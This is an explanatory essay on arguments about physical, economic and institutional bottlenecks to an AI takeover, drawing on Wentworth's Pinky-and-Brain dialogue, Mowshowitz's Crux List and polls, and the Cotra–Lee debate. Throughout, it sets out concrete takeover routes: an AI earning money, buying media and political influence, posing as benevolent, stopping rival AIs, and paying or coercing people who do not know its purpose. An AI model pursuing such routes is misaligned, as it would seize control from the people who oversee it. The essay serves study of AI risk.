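# Zvi Mowshowitz and the potential bottlenecks to an AI takeover

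## The 2021 dialogue and Mowshowitz's 2023 list of questions

An AI takeover is a scenario in which AI systems gain control over the world's future without human consent. Arguments that this could happen usually start from artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do roughly any intellectual task a person can, and from the expectation that such a system would go on to think faster and better than people. Some sceptics accept both points but argue that intelligence alone would not be enough to take over. An AI would also need money, cooperation, laboratories and factories, and would have to get them from people who can refuse. Those who take the danger seriously reply that a sufficiently capable AI would find ways around these obstacles, or that people would give it much of what it needed.

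Such an obstacle is usually called a bottleneck, the scarce input that limits how fast a whole process can go, however plentiful the other inputs are. Someone who wants a new kitchen may spend two weeks on the design and then wait six weeks for a joiner to build the cupboards. If the designer thought a thousand times faster, the design would take almost no time, but the cupboards would still take six weeks. The joiner's work is a non-cognitive bottleneck, meaning a limit that more or faster thinking does not remove.

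Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the size of the effect. If *f* is the share of a project's time that faster thinking cannot shorten, and everything else runs *s* times faster, the whole project runs 1/(*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*) times faster. However large *s* is, this figure cannot exceed 1/*f*. For the kitchen, *f* is three quarters, so even instant design makes the job only a third faster. If a tenth of a project's time goes to waiting for concrete to set or cells to grow, thinking a thousand times faster speeds up the whole project slightly less than tenfold.

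The formula takes *f* as given, but people disagree about its value. A clever designer may notice that a shop across town sells ready-made cupboards, which cuts the six weeks to two days. It is hard to settle in the abstract how much of a takeover could be sped up by this kind of cleverness. A fictional dialogue from 2021 and a list of questions that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published in 2023 both lay out the problem at length, though neither is a finished argument.

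Zvi Mowshowitz writes a blog that began with rationality, turned to Covid and then to AI, according to a guide for new subscribers that he updated in 2026. He considers himself a member of the rationalist community, a loose movement around the forum LessWrong whose members try to reason better. He also runs Balsa Research, a small policy non-profit. On AI, he writes that everyone will die unless people solve a number of extremely hard problems on the first attempt.

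### Wentworth's dialogue

John Wentworth wrote the dialogue, not Mowshowitz. Wentworth is a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists *Potential Bottlenecks to Taking Over The World* under his username, johnswentworth, with the date 6 July 2021. Mowshowitz's entries on the same index page are weekly Covid updates.

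Wentworth presented the piece as a fictional snippet from an "AI Vignettes Day". Vignettes are short, concrete future histories of AI, which the research group AI Impacts was encouraging people to write. In mid-June, Kokotajlo (2021), in *Vignettes workshop*, announced an online workshop that he organised with Katja Grace. According to AI Impacts' *Vignettes Workshop*, it took place on 25 and 26 June. Participants wrote a plausible history, read one another's, criticised the implausible parts and tried again. One sample objection was that the US government would surely do something at that point. The vignettes did not need literary merit, and participants did not need to start with realistic views.

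According to AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), the organisers wanted to check that abstract views about AI, especially about extinction and safety, have at least one plausible concrete version. They also hoped to get people thinking about more of the feasible futures, since considering only a few introduces bias. The project had no systematic method for choosing an unbiased selection of scenarios, so a scenario's inclusion is not evidence that it is likely. Some contributors did write down what they expected. Kokotajlo described his median future in *What 2026 Looks Like*, posted that August, while Wentworth took a different approach.

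Mowshowitz based his two characters on the cartoon *Pinky and the Brain*, in which a laboratory mouse tries every night to take over the world. In the dialogue, Pinky is software, version 3.41.08, and Brian is its user. An earlier version of Pinky proposed buying every property above the 39th floor and then melting the polar ice caps, so that the survivors would have to rent. New code has since made Pinky much better at reasoning about constraints. When Brian asks how soon they can take over, Pinky answers that it would take at least 15 years if current conditions stayed constant. Brian is appalled, and spends the rest of the conversation trying to find out why it would take so long.

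Pinky is not a weak machine. Wentworth gives it four advantages over human thinkers:

| Advantage | Size | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cognition | 10^8 times lower | Thinking that costs $100 million in salaries costs one dollar |
| Speed of cognition | 10^3 times higher | A year of uninterrupted thought takes under nine hours |
| Working memory | 10^2 times larger | Pinky can keep a hundred times as much in mind at once |
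| Recall | Perfect | Pinky forgets nothing |

At that speed, 15 calendar years allow 15,000 years of thinking. Pinky says this is enough to take over a few industries and make a lot of money. The delay comes from markets and institutions, the pace of experiments and construction, and people who eventually say no.

The 15 years are a rough lower bound. Pinky gives durations for some of the stages, but Wentworth shows no calculation that produces the total. Nothing in the story makes a takeover impossible. Pinky treats every obstacle as a delay and looks for the fastest way around or through it.

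Brian wants the takeover, and Pinky does what Brian asks. Wentworth sets aside whether an AI would want power and whether it would obey its owner, two questions that occupy most writing on the subject, and asks only whether it could succeed. This makes the dialogue a cleaner test of bottlenecks than a story about a rebellious machine. It also makes the dialogue a borderline case of AI takeover, since only the human giving the orders consents to it.

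The preface matters more than anything Pinky says. In it, Wentworth says the scenario assumes that cognition is "not that taut" an economic constraint. *Constraints and Slackness as a Worldview Generator*, a LessWrong essay, also describes constraints as taut or slack, using capital as an example. When capital is a taut constraint, people do tasks that machines could do, and investment in machines earns high returns. The opposite holds when capital is slack. For cognition, the assumption means that abundant cheap thinking would change the economy less than one might expect, because other things would run short first. Wentworth specifies these other limits: even after AI arrives, physical experiments remain the fastest route to new technology, coordination remains hard, the stock market stays reasonably efficient, and building physical objects still takes a lot of time and resources.

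He then adds that he does not think this is true, only that it is useful to think about. The 15 years are therefore what he thinks might follow if the sceptics were right about how hard the non-cognitive part is, not his forecast. The dialogue does not rebut the sceptics either, since Brian never shows that any of the bottlenecks is weak. It is most useful as a list of what a person has to believe to expect such a capable machine to be delayed for long.

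His disclaimer covers the assumptions as a whole, and he does not say which are true and which are false. In the comments under the dialogue, a reader objected that Pinky treats coordination among its own copies as insoluble without giving an argument. Wentworth replied that he did not expect the problem to be hard, but that he knew of no compelling evidence that it was easy, and that the story was about the world in which it is hard. His own research points towards coordination being easier. AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an interview on a podcast about AI risk, covers his plan to understand agency through natural abstractions. The plan rests on the hypothesis that different minds looking at the same world tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts, which would make it easier for them to understand one another.

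### *The Crux List*

Wentworth fixed a set of answers and worked out what followed from them, whereas Mowshowitz's *The Crux List* (2023) consists almost entirely of questions. A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about a larger dispute. Here the larger dispute is about how likely a catastrophe from loss of control of AGI is, both overall and if someone builds AGI. A person who comes to think that AGI is unlikely this century should lower the overall probability but may leave the conditional one unchanged.

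Mowshowitz included a question if he was very uncertain of the answer or had seen people disagree strongly with his view of it. A change of mind about the answer also had to be capable of shifting one of the two probabilities. The presence of a question therefore does not reveal what he thinks the answer is, though his phrasing sometimes shows a leaning. After asking whether intelligence might level off around the human level, so that more of it achieves little, he expresses doubt without arguing for it, adding, "If so, how in the world would that actually work?"

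The list is an outline, with narrower questions nested under broad ones. Mowshowitz starts with what would count as a catastrophe, having seen a Twitter thread in which people disagreed strongly over most of 20 concrete scenarios. In one test case, close to Brian's, he asks whether it counts as losing control if AGIs carry out the commands of people who intend a catastrophe. He then turns to alignment, the speed of AI progress, warning signs, regulation and whether anyone can know such things. Some entries are only placeholders. He writes "Countably infinite examples" under reasonable proposals for alignment and "Uncountably infinite examples", a larger infinity, under bad ones.

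Mowshowitz's questions relevant to bottlenecks are scattered among those on how an AGI on the internet might gather resources, what greater intelligence can physically achieve, robotics, and whether people could shut down an uncontrolled AGI, his term for one that no person or organisation directs or can reliably stop. In one entry, which comes close to the sceptics' whole thesis, he asks whether AGIs might lack the power to take control because they have no physical presence, despite their intelligence and ability to persuade people or buy help. He then asks whether humans would choose to hand over control to them anyway.

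Mowshowitz draws one firm conclusion from the length of the list, that there is "no compact central disagreement" about AI risk. He sees many disagreements, which affect one another and which people approach with different instincts and experience. A commenter asked whether anything is a crux if everything is. Mowshowitz replied that the answer was generally no, and that this was one of his main points. He had written the list partly to show that no single answer would deal with a large portion of the debate.

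The illustration is weaker than he makes it sound. Anyone who collects every question that people disagree about will get a long list, even if three or four of the questions largely determine people's conclusions. To show that the influence is spread across many questions, one would need to know how far each answer moves people's probabilities, which the list does not measure. Another commenter thought some of the entries were unlikely to be important cruxes. The reply was that many of them probably were not crucial to the overall picture, but that people had relied on all of them in arguments, or that they might change the respondent's own model. That is a good reason to keep them on the list, but a shorter list might still include most of what determines people's conclusions.

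Other readers wanted the list to begin with a definition of intelligence, and the exchange soon turned to the meaning of AGI. One participant had noticed people on LessWrong using the term in two incompatible ways. Some meant a machine that can reason about a wide variety of problems and learn new things, a standard this participant thought GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, more or less met. Others meant a machine capable of wiping out all humans. Asking whether a shortage of factories would stop an AGI makes sense if the term means a system that can do any intellectual task, but not if an AGI is by definition able to kill everyone.

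Many of the questions on Mowshowitz's list are about how likely some event is under some condition. He warns that such questions often come from hopeful thinking, or from picking a non-catastrophic ending and reasoning backwards to the steps that would produce it. They expose disagreements and sometimes lead to a good idea, but he advises that a person who wants to understand the situation usually does better to take the scenario as given and ask what happens. For instance, if an AI has plenty of money but no factory, someone looking for reassurance would stop at that obstacle. Following his advice means going on to ask what the AI does the next day, whom it pays, and what those people do with the money.

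Wentworth's dialogue largely passes this test, because Brian keeps making Pinky say what comes next. But it is still only one scenario, and Mowshowitz devotes several questions to how much one scenario can prove. He asks whether those who warn of danger, or those who promise safety, must describe a particular course of events, whether showing that this course is blocked means things will go the other way, and whether one can multiply the probabilities of its steps. He leaves these questions open. If a plan has ten steps, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of working, multiplying gives it about an 11 per cent chance of success, assuming it has no alternatives. An AI whose fourth step failed could try a different fourth step, so its true chance would depend on how many alternatives it had. Pinky's estimate of fifteen years has the same limitation. It is based on the shortest path Pinky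 can find under Wentworth's constraints, and it would shrink if there were a shorter one that Wentworth had not thought of.

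## Money, political influence and coordination among copies

Pinky's plan for gaining power starts with ordinary paid work. Pinky will write code, books, music and contracts, design games and talk to customers, faster and at a larger scale than any person could. Pinky says many buyers of code or contracts cannot tell a better product from a worse one, but they do notice a lower price and good people skills. The stock market plays only a small part in the plan, because it is fairly efficient and Pinky and Brian have little money to start with.

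In the short term, Pinky expects to take over all software and advertising, most of the media, and nearly every remote call centre and help desk. This will take a few years and leave Brian with "low-single-digit trillions of dollars" and direct control over most media and software.

Wentworth gives Pinky no competitors, so it can charge slightly less than people do and, because its costs are far lower, keep the difference. Other systems with the same costs would undercut it and one another until prices fell close to the cost of computing, and most of the trillions would go to customers. In *The Crux List*, Mowshowitz asks whether competition between AGIs could drive the profit on every task to zero, so that they never accumulate resources. He also asks how far an AGI could get by legal means, or without revealing that it exists. He lists more possible sources of income than Pinky has, including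 gambling, cryptocurrency, borrowing, scams, blackmail and taking over existing businesses.

Mowshowitz addressed some of these questions in 2023, when he ran a series of Twitter polls about a hostile artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system smarter and much faster than people, loose on the internet. He ruled out self-improvement and fundamentally new technology, which makes the exercise his nearest equivalent to Wentworth's dialogue. The ASI had to follow a plan that any person could understand: make money, pay people to do things, stop other ASIs from existing, and accumulate power. To anyone who doubted that it could make money, he wrote, "I don't know what to tell you." He considered stopping the other ASIs the decisive step, since any that survived could fight back. Of his respondents, 43.7 per cent thought this would probably work and 48.6 per cent thought it would not. He warned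 that the sample was biased, so the figures are weak evidence of public opinion. He himself expects a lone ASI to get rich easily and thinks rivals are the main obstacle.

### Trading

In a comment under the dialogue, one reader objected that Pinky underrates the stock market, and that an AGI might make 2 per cent a day by combining many sources of information and anticipating other traders' moves. That rate would multiply capital about 141 times over 250 trading days. An account of $10,000 would grow to $1.4 million after one year, $200 million after two, $28 billion after three and $4 trillion after four, about as much as Pinky hopes to earn from several industries. By then, a 2 per cent daily gain would be $80 billion, which would have to come from other traders.

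Another commenter explained why the growth would stop long before that. Suppose a drug company's shares cost $10 and the AGI has worked out that they will be worth $20 once the company publishes its trial results. Only so many shares are for sale below $20, and buying them pushes the price up until the profit is gone. If there are a million such shares, spread evenly over prices from $10 to $20, the AGI pays $15 on average and makes $5 million. It makes the same $5 million whether it starts with $15 million or $15 billion. To earn $80 billion in a day, it would need 16,000 such opportunities. The commenter noted that successful hedge funds already have this problem, because their trades move the price more as they manage more money.

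The reply was that an AGI could keep finding new mispricings, because market prices reflect only what today's traders can discover with today's tools. An AGI with access to Google's or Facebook's data might learn who is taking part in a drug trial and how they are doing. Unlike a hedge fund, an AGI can double its brainpower at will by running more instances of itself, then repeat the search. By the time it ran out of bargains, it would probably account for a large share of all trading. The sceptical commenter accepted some of this but pointed out that a short-term trader needs shares whose price people will soon move in a predictable direction, and most price movements are random.

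These positions are compatible. More searching would find more mispricings, but each would yield a limited profit and there are only so many to find, so the AGI's wealth would grow very fast at first and then more slowly. Wentworth thought an AI could make that kind of return on a fairly small account but would find it much harder at scale. That would be enough to solve Pinky's shortage of starting capital, though it would not replace the years of building up a business.

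The sceptical commenter also suggested betting against a weak company and then publishing evidence of its weakness, a strategy that depends less on finding bargains. A less scrupulous trader could invent the evidence. In *AI #13*, a newsletter from May 2023, Mowshowitz covered an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon. Several news sources reported it as real, and the S&P 500 fell 30 points within minutes, losing about $500 billion in market value, before recovering once people learned that the picture was fake. He did not think the fake was especially impressive, and suspected that someone might have made a lot of money from it. The quick recovery limits what one can conclude from the episode, since traders who have been fooled once will be slower to sell the next time.

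### From media to policy

Pinky allows five years to dominate the media, because audiences and media companies change their habits slowly, and another five to gain de facto control over most policy. Brian assumes that whoever owns the media can decide what people believe. Pinky says that consumers' tastes in stories and symbols mainly drive the media instead, so an outlet that pushed an unwelcome story would presumably lose its audience to one that did not.

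Media companies do have a lot of influence over Schelling points, which are options people choose because they expect others to choose them too. Pinky's example is which candidates count as "serious" in a presidential primary. A donor may prefer an obscure candidate but give her money to a better-known one because she expects everyone else to do the same. An owner of many outlets could fill the shortlist with candidates who share the owner's views on, say, banking rules, and let the public attach whatever story it likes to each candidate. Pinky would still have little control over the big symbolic issues, but considers them largely irrelevant.

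Wentworth offers no evidence for this beyond Pinky's remark that it has analyzed the data. The idea is plausible for technical rules that few voters have an opinion about. It is less convincing when voters treat the policy itself as a symbol, and they could easily come to see an AI that owned most of a country's newspapers that way.

In his write-up of the polls, Mowshowitz suggested that an ASI could gain influence more directly by buying it. It could look for natural allies and people eager to sell, and present itself as benevolent if that helped. Each gain in influence would then help it make the next. Some people had objected that humans would already be using such methods if they worked. He answered that people lack the skill and the time, coordinate badly, fear retaliation and mostly do not want to rule anyone. But he admitted that these explanations "only go so far" and that he was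 puzzled not to see more such attempts. A commenter called this a giant hole in the model and said their own model had it too. If something nobody has identified protects societies from ambitious people, it might also protect them from an ambitious AI.

Mowshowitz's later posts rely less on the AI being cunning. In early 2025, on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, he described a baseline scenario in which nothing more dramatic goes wrong first and developers succeed in aligning AI with its users. People still voluntarily give AIs more and more power, until AIs control the future and a growing share of its real resources, without any AI needing to capture the media.

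Pinky's ten years also depend on how quickly people and companies adopt new technology. Mowshowitz addressed this in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), a post about a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down. He thought the scenario's economic growth in the 2030s was optimistic. But he wrote that with sufficiently advanced AI, slow adoption "stops being an issue for long", and that people who pretend otherwise are denying the premise or being silly. He stated this firmly but offered little argument for it, and in the same post he conceded that he had found no compelling way to convince sceptics such as the journalist Timothy Lee that such systems "could and would do all the things".

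### Copies that drift apart

Pinky says that even control over policy would not give it as much power as Brian wants, because somebody has to carry out the orders. The obvious solution is to fill the organisation with copies of Pinky, but Wentworth sees an obstacle in ontology divergence, where two minds, or two copies of one AI, come to describe the world with different concepts. If one copy runs a hospital and another runs a mine, each will develop concepts suited to its own work, and eventually an instruction from one may not mean the same thing to the other.

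Pinky sees two ways to prevent this. The AI can fix the structure of every copy's world-model, but then the copies can barely learn or specialise. Or it can synchronise them fully at regular intervals, which requires an enormous amount of data. Pinky gives no figures, but if each of 1,000 copies had to pass on what it had learned to every other copy, each round would take 999,000 transfers. A central hub would reduce the number of transfers, but every copy would still have to absorb the lessons of the other 999.

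If the copies are left to diverge, selection will favour those that appear most successful. Suppose headquarters gives larger budgets to the divisions that report the best results. Some copies will have drifted towards habits that happen to improve the reports more than the results, and those copies will come to run more and more of the organisation, even if none of them intends any harm. Pinky says human middle managers would also soon game any incentives it could design.

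One reader asked whether any theorem shows that robust coordination requires full synchronisation. Wentworth did not offer one, and repeated that he did not expect the barrier to be real. He still took it seriously because of what he calls the pointers problem, which is that the things a mind wants may make sense only within its own model of the world. For example, a customer can ask a joiner for cupboards that are "easy to reach" because both have arms and have cooked in kitchens. A mind without that background would need a much longer explanation.

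Wentworth wrote that the need for shared background would stop an AI only if the amount required rose very steeply with the complexity of the task, and if splitting a complex task into simple ones were prohibitively difficult. He found the second condition realistic. The reader remained doubtful, because people are good at packing complicated ideas into abstractions and sharing them without comparing their entire models of the world. That is a good objection to Pinky's pair of options. A hospital and a mine can share a budget and a calendar without sharing everything they know, and copies of one AI would start with far more in common than two human managers do.

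Mowshowitz mostly asks whether AGIs can trust one another. *The Crux List* asks whether they could coordinate better than humans by reading each other's source code, or by building a new AGI with known code and goals and giving it resources as a guarantee. He came closer to an answer in *AI #13*, where he restated in plain language an item from a list of alignment problems by the researcher known as Davidad, a list he called reasonably good. He wrote that superintelligent programs can see each other's code and provably modify their own, so they can reliably agree on joint priorities and how to divide resources, while humans cannot do this and may be left out.

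This is hard to do with today's AI systems because most of their behavior depends on billions of numbers set during training. In the same newsletter, Mowshowitz noted that nobody understands many of these systems' mechanisms. An AI would have to understand another system's numbers before it could rely on a promise contained in them. Even a proven promise helps only if both sides mean the same thing by its terms, which Pinky doubts.

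In his write-up of the polls, Mowshowitz presumed that functional decision theory would solve any problem of cooperation among copies. Under this theory, an agent chooses as though it were deciding for every system that runs the same reasoning, so two copies that could each gain by cheating the other will both refrain. This resolves conflicting motives but does not prevent misunderstandings. For those, he relied on the copies' similarity and speed, which he thought would let them coordinate orders of magnitude better than any existing company or government, though not without difficulty.

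### Outcompeting existing institutions

Brian answers that a takeover requires only better coordination than existing institutions manage, not perfect coordination. Pinky replies that they would replace dysfunctional institutions with new dysfunctional ones, and that Brian could become the figurehead but would have as little real control as today's figureheads. Pinky therefore settles on a single, centralised Pinky as the shortest path.

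Mowshowitz made a similar proposal in case copies did not cooperate. He wrote that even one copy would be fast enough to act as hundreds or thousands of bosses at once, with an ordinary human organisation beneath them. Pinky thinks a thousand times faster than a person and never sleeps, so in a week it does as many hours of thinking as 4,200 managers working 40 hours each. If each manager could supervise ten people, Pinky could direct 42,000 employees without middle management. That is enough for a large company, but in anything larger, such as a national government, the problem of unreliable subordinates would return.

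Human rulers have the same problem, and some of them still gain control of whole countries. Mowshowitz also argues that if imperfect coordination were enough to stop an ASI, today's human organisations could not exist either. Pinky's standard is stricter than the one rulers have had to meet, because it requires orders to be carried out as intended all the way down, whereas a dictator only needs enough obedience to stay ahead of his rivals.

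Pinky's reply also addresses only whether Brian would be in control. If thousands of copies ran the world's companies and ministries while slowly drifting apart, neither Brian, the original Pinky, nor the rest of humanity would be in charge. Ontology divergence could prevent one AI from ruling everything and still leave the future controlled by many AIs that no longer quite understand one another.

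## Experiments, factories and robots

Brian then asks whether they could bypass institutions and take over physically. If Pinky could print microscopic robots (nanobots) that build copies of themselves, it would not need managers or voters. Pinky replies that thinking is not the main obstacle to useful nanobots. In principle it could find a design by simulation alone, but that would take exponential computing power.

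Wentworth does not explain why the cost grows, but the cost of exact simulation in quantum physics grows this way. In the simplest case, each extra particle doubles how many numbers a computer has to store, so 300 particles would take more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. If computers became 10^8 times cheaper, the same budget would cover only about 27 more particles. Chemists use approximations instead, which they then have to check against experiments.

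Pinky therefore needs a laboratory, and it cannot just 3D print the equipment. It will probably build an automated one, which it expects to work 100 or 1,000 times faster than human experimenters, "not 10^8x". The comparison is a little unfair, because 10^8 is Pinky's advantage in cost, while its advantage in speed is only 10^3. A laboratory 1,000 times faster than humans would keep up with a single Pinky. But because its thinking is so cheap, Pinky can pursue millions of ideas at once, and it would have to test them all with the same equipment.

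Brian also thinks that working nanobots could do only fairly simple things for a long time, because precise control takes so much power and computation. A reader of the dialogue agreed, pointing out that living cells are already highly optimised nanobots and have many limitations. But cells are also a good reason not to dismiss the idea, since some bacteria copy themselves within hours.

### Fusion and the pace of experiments

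Pinky thinks fusion power research could go at most 100 times faster than it does now, mostly because Pinky would cut out a slow funding system that pays for the wrong things. Building and running the experiments would speed up less than tenfold. Finding a viable design would take at least two years, plus time to acquire resources beforehand and build the plants afterwards.

If experiments take up 10 months of a 100-month project, making them ten times faster and everything else instant would cut the project to one month, a hundredfold speed-up. If they take up 50 months, the project would take five months, a speed-up of only twentyfold. Pinky's limit of 100 therefore depends on experiments taking up no more than about a tenth of the time in fusion research. That seems low for a field in which a single machine can take more than a decade to build, so Pinky may be too optimistic here.

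To shorten either project further, Pinky would have to run the experiments faster or do fewer of them. Transformer's *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy* applies the same reasoning to whole economies. It divides them into an intelligence sector, where people can work remotely by processing information, and a physical sector, where the work requires physical presence. It treats the two as complements, so abundant intelligence becomes less valuable when there is too little physical work to go with it.

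In *The Crux List*, Mowshowitz asks whether nanotechnology or synthetic biology is physically possible, how difficult it is, and whether existing infrastructure would be enough for someone who knew enough. He then asks whether an AI could gain that knowledge by calculation alone and, if not, how many rounds of experiment it would need. Wentworth assumed answers to most of these questions for Pinky.

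In a post about AI and economic growth, Mowshowitz accepted that physical actions take time, but wrote that many claims that only an experiment could reveal something are "very wrong, again a Skill Issue". "Skill issue" is gamers' slang for a failure caused by the player's lack of skill rather than by the game. His view is plausible where people run experiments because they haven't thought through the data they already have. One commenter on a related discussion imagined an AGI appearing in 1760 with little knowledge of the world. It would need many experiments to work out physics, though far fewer than people needed. An AGI today could start from everything people have learned since then.

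The claim is harder to defend where nobody has the data yet. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* gives the example of new materials for touch sensors. An AI could suggest how to space the sensors, but a simulation can't fully replace testing how the material holds up to a month of intense use. Engineers can shorten some of these tests by overloading or heating the material. The magazine expects very good AI to reduce the number of prototypes but not eliminate them, so manufacturing and testing them would be the bottleneck.

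Mowshowitz does not think a takeover depends on any of this. He complains that when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, names nanotechnology as a way a superintelligence might win, people reply that nanotechnology is impossible, so there is nothing to worry about. Mowshowitz sees nanotechnology as only an example of what such a system might do. This is why he excluded new technology from his polls, and he still expected the AI to win without it.

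### Replacing human workers

Without nanobots, Pinky needs ordinary robots. Acquiring and controlling one humanoid robot is easy, it says, but replacing humanity takes a great many, along with factories, suppliers for every material and component, power, and maintenance. For at least ten years, perhaps longer, having people build things will be cheaper than killing them and using robots, "but certainly not indefinitely".

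Pinky's estimate is about when an AI could do without people, but it may gain control of them long before then. Most factory owners control their businesses even though they depend on their workers. In the write-up of his polls, Mowshowitz argued that once an ASI can stop rivals from appearing, "it does not much matter how long things take to play out". If he is right, ten years of dependence on human labour would delay extinction but would not prevent a takeover.

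A delay is still useful if people take advantage of it. The magazine Noema, which published a sceptical essay on rogue superintelligence, describes the physical limits as natural checkpoints at which researchers can reduce the risk. Another commenter argued that much of the probability of doom depends on the assumption that superintelligence makes logistics trivial. If logistics remain difficult, an AI cannot attack immediately, and people have a better chance of controlling it or making a deal with it.

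*The Crux List* also asks what it would take to "solve robotics", whether AGI would still be unable to do it, and whether humans would fail even with enough time and resources. Anyone who answers yes to either of the last two questions then has to explain why it would be so hard. Mowshowitz seems to expect robotics to follow from advanced AI. He wrote that thinking about AI's later effects without robotics is like thinking about the steam engine without railroads. In the polls, he considered it trivial for an ASI already in control of the world to automate its infrastructure, and found the idea that people would stay necessary for long "rather silly". He did not say how long he meant, so this may not conflict with Pinky's ten years.

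### Cotra and Lee on self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, made this question more precise in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026). Cotra described a population of AI systems, with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AIs would have to repair everything that broke. To keep growing, they would eventually also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch those into chips. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

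She chose the milestone because AIs that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy themselves. But she thinks AIs could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while still relying on people for key physical tasks.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagreed with Cotra's dates. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between them arranged by the magazine *Asterisk*, he put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it would never happen.

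Cotra and Lee both accepted that manufacturers were already producing thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and Cotra said that these were not very useful yet. She thinks the main reason is that the AI controlling them isn't good enough, and she believes the same was true of self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI would make existing robot bodies much more useful. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it requires exactly the right amount of force.

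According to Inference Magazine, a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while a hand made by the robot company Unitree has 94 tactile sensors. An average man can lift 20 kilograms with each hand, while one of the most advanced five-fingered robot hands can lift 4. However, a reader replied that people can operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control after hours of practice, and remembered seeing a remotely operated robot fold sheets and clear a table about ten years earlier. He argued that an AI that could not do at least as well would hardly count as the product of an intelligence explosion. If he is right, better software could get far more out of current hardware, though an operator cannot supply strength or a sense of touch that the hand lacks.

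Lee does not consider hands decisive either. He said cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. He is more worried about repairs, because a person can work for decades, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week is not economically viable. He had seen something similar with Starship, whose delivery robots are simple boxes on wheels that travel at four miles an hour. Six years after he wrote that the robots seemed about to be everywhere, the company was far bigger but the robots were still not everywhere, and he could not say exactly why.

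His other main doubt concerns knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production. Cotra replied that companies will train AIs on these tasks because automating them is profitable, and that more capable AIs could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. In her post, she doubted that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AIs had the necessary abilities. Her reply is convincing for chip factories, where the profits are large, but less so for the thousands of minor suppliers they depend on. For those suppliers, she relies on general-purpose robots that can learn almost any job.

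### How fast robots could multiply

Cotra asked Lee whether one should simply extend the trend in robot production if everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee accepted that costs fall predictably once mass production starts, but said repairability is much harder to forecast.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research group calls a rough note, suggests that with today's physical technology and plentiful AI labour, the number of robots could double in about a year. The most recent doubling took six years. One of its calculations assumes a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and can do any manual job. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year, so a robot that worked day and night at twice the average worker's productivity would do $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five months. Forethought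 raises this estimate to between one and two years to account for building new factories, then lowers it to about one year because AI would replace the human thinking that is now part of a robot's cost.

Repairs could make the robot unprofitable. At $240,000 a year, it earns about $4,600 a week. If it broke down every week and each repair cost more than that, it would never pay for itself, no matter how capable the AI controlling it was.

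Once robots are reliable, doubling their number every year would take it from 10,000 to 100 million, the lower of two figures that Lee mentioned, in about 13 years. That is consistent with Pinky's ten years or more, and with Lee's own estimate of 10 to 20 years from a working prototype to mass use. Forethought also expects growth to accelerate as manufacturers gain experience and robots become cheaper. If the growth rate doubled each time the number of robots had doubled three times, which is the middle of Forethought's range, the same increase would take less than six years.

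Daniel Kokotajlo, who organised the vignettes workshop, expects an even faster change. According to Luisa Rodriguez's summary, he thinks superintelligent systems could create a robot economy in months by converting car factories, as governments did in wartime, and controlling the robots from data centres. Carmakers build roughly 90 million vehicles a year, so at one robot per car the converted factories would reach Lee's 100 million in little more than a year. They would first need hands and joint motors in quantities that no supplier makes. The estimate depends heavily on how much existing infrastructure an AI can reuse. Mowshowitz raises this question about nanotechnology, but it matters just as much for robots.

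Cotra also thinks superintelligent systems might bypass the robot industry by directing people and machines in biological research until they had small, self-replicating devices. She finds it hard to be confident that this is very unlikely. Lee agreed that enough smart AI would probably figure something out, but thought it might take decades.

### People as the AI's hands

An AI that cannot replace human workers can still employ them. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AIs takes tens of millions of people, and she wants researchers to track this number. If it fell to a few thousand, an AI could manage with people it had coerced or who had willingly changed sides. Lee does not expect a few thousand to be enough. A robot may do 99 per cent of a job at a mine in Chile, but if the remaining 1 per cent needs a person, that person has to be in Chile. Adding up all such jobs, he arrived at a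 very large number of people, possibly tens of millions.

Lee had already made a broader argument about the physical world in 2023, in his newsletter Understanding AI. He wrote that nobody can control the world without manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start with none of them. In the comments, he imagined an AI that wanted to build an army and had a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million virtual workers. It would need a permit for any large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The factory's workers would realise that they were building killer robots, and some would tell the government. If the AI chose a deserted island instead, it would first have to build ports and airports, and the deliveries would attract attention. Small secret workshops could produce plenty of small arms, but not the heavy weapons needed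 to win a global war.

This is a good argument against a secret robot army, but a weaker one against an AI that hires people for ordinary jobs whose purpose they do not know. One of Lee's readers described an Amazon warehouse where workers pick and pack items as a machine directs. A rogue AI that controlled the system could send any products anywhere without the staff noticing. Lee's readers also pointed out that anyone can earn money at a remote job and use it to pay people in cities they will never visit. A reader of another Understanding AI article expected an AI to pay or persuade people "to be its hands as needed".

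Mowshowitz takes the same view. He called it "patently absurd" to say that being on the internet prevents an AI from physically killing anyone, since it can hire people to do things that kill. He is clearly right about individual killings, but Lee's objection is about scale. An AI that needs millions of people to work towards its goals has to keep most of them ignorant or willing.

Lee's preferred safeguard is for people not to give AI control of weapons and other key infrastructure. When a reader quoted a science-fiction novel in which AIs gradually take over communications and weapons systems, Lee called it "totally plausible" that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. So the physical barrier he describes depends partly on people choosing to maintain it.

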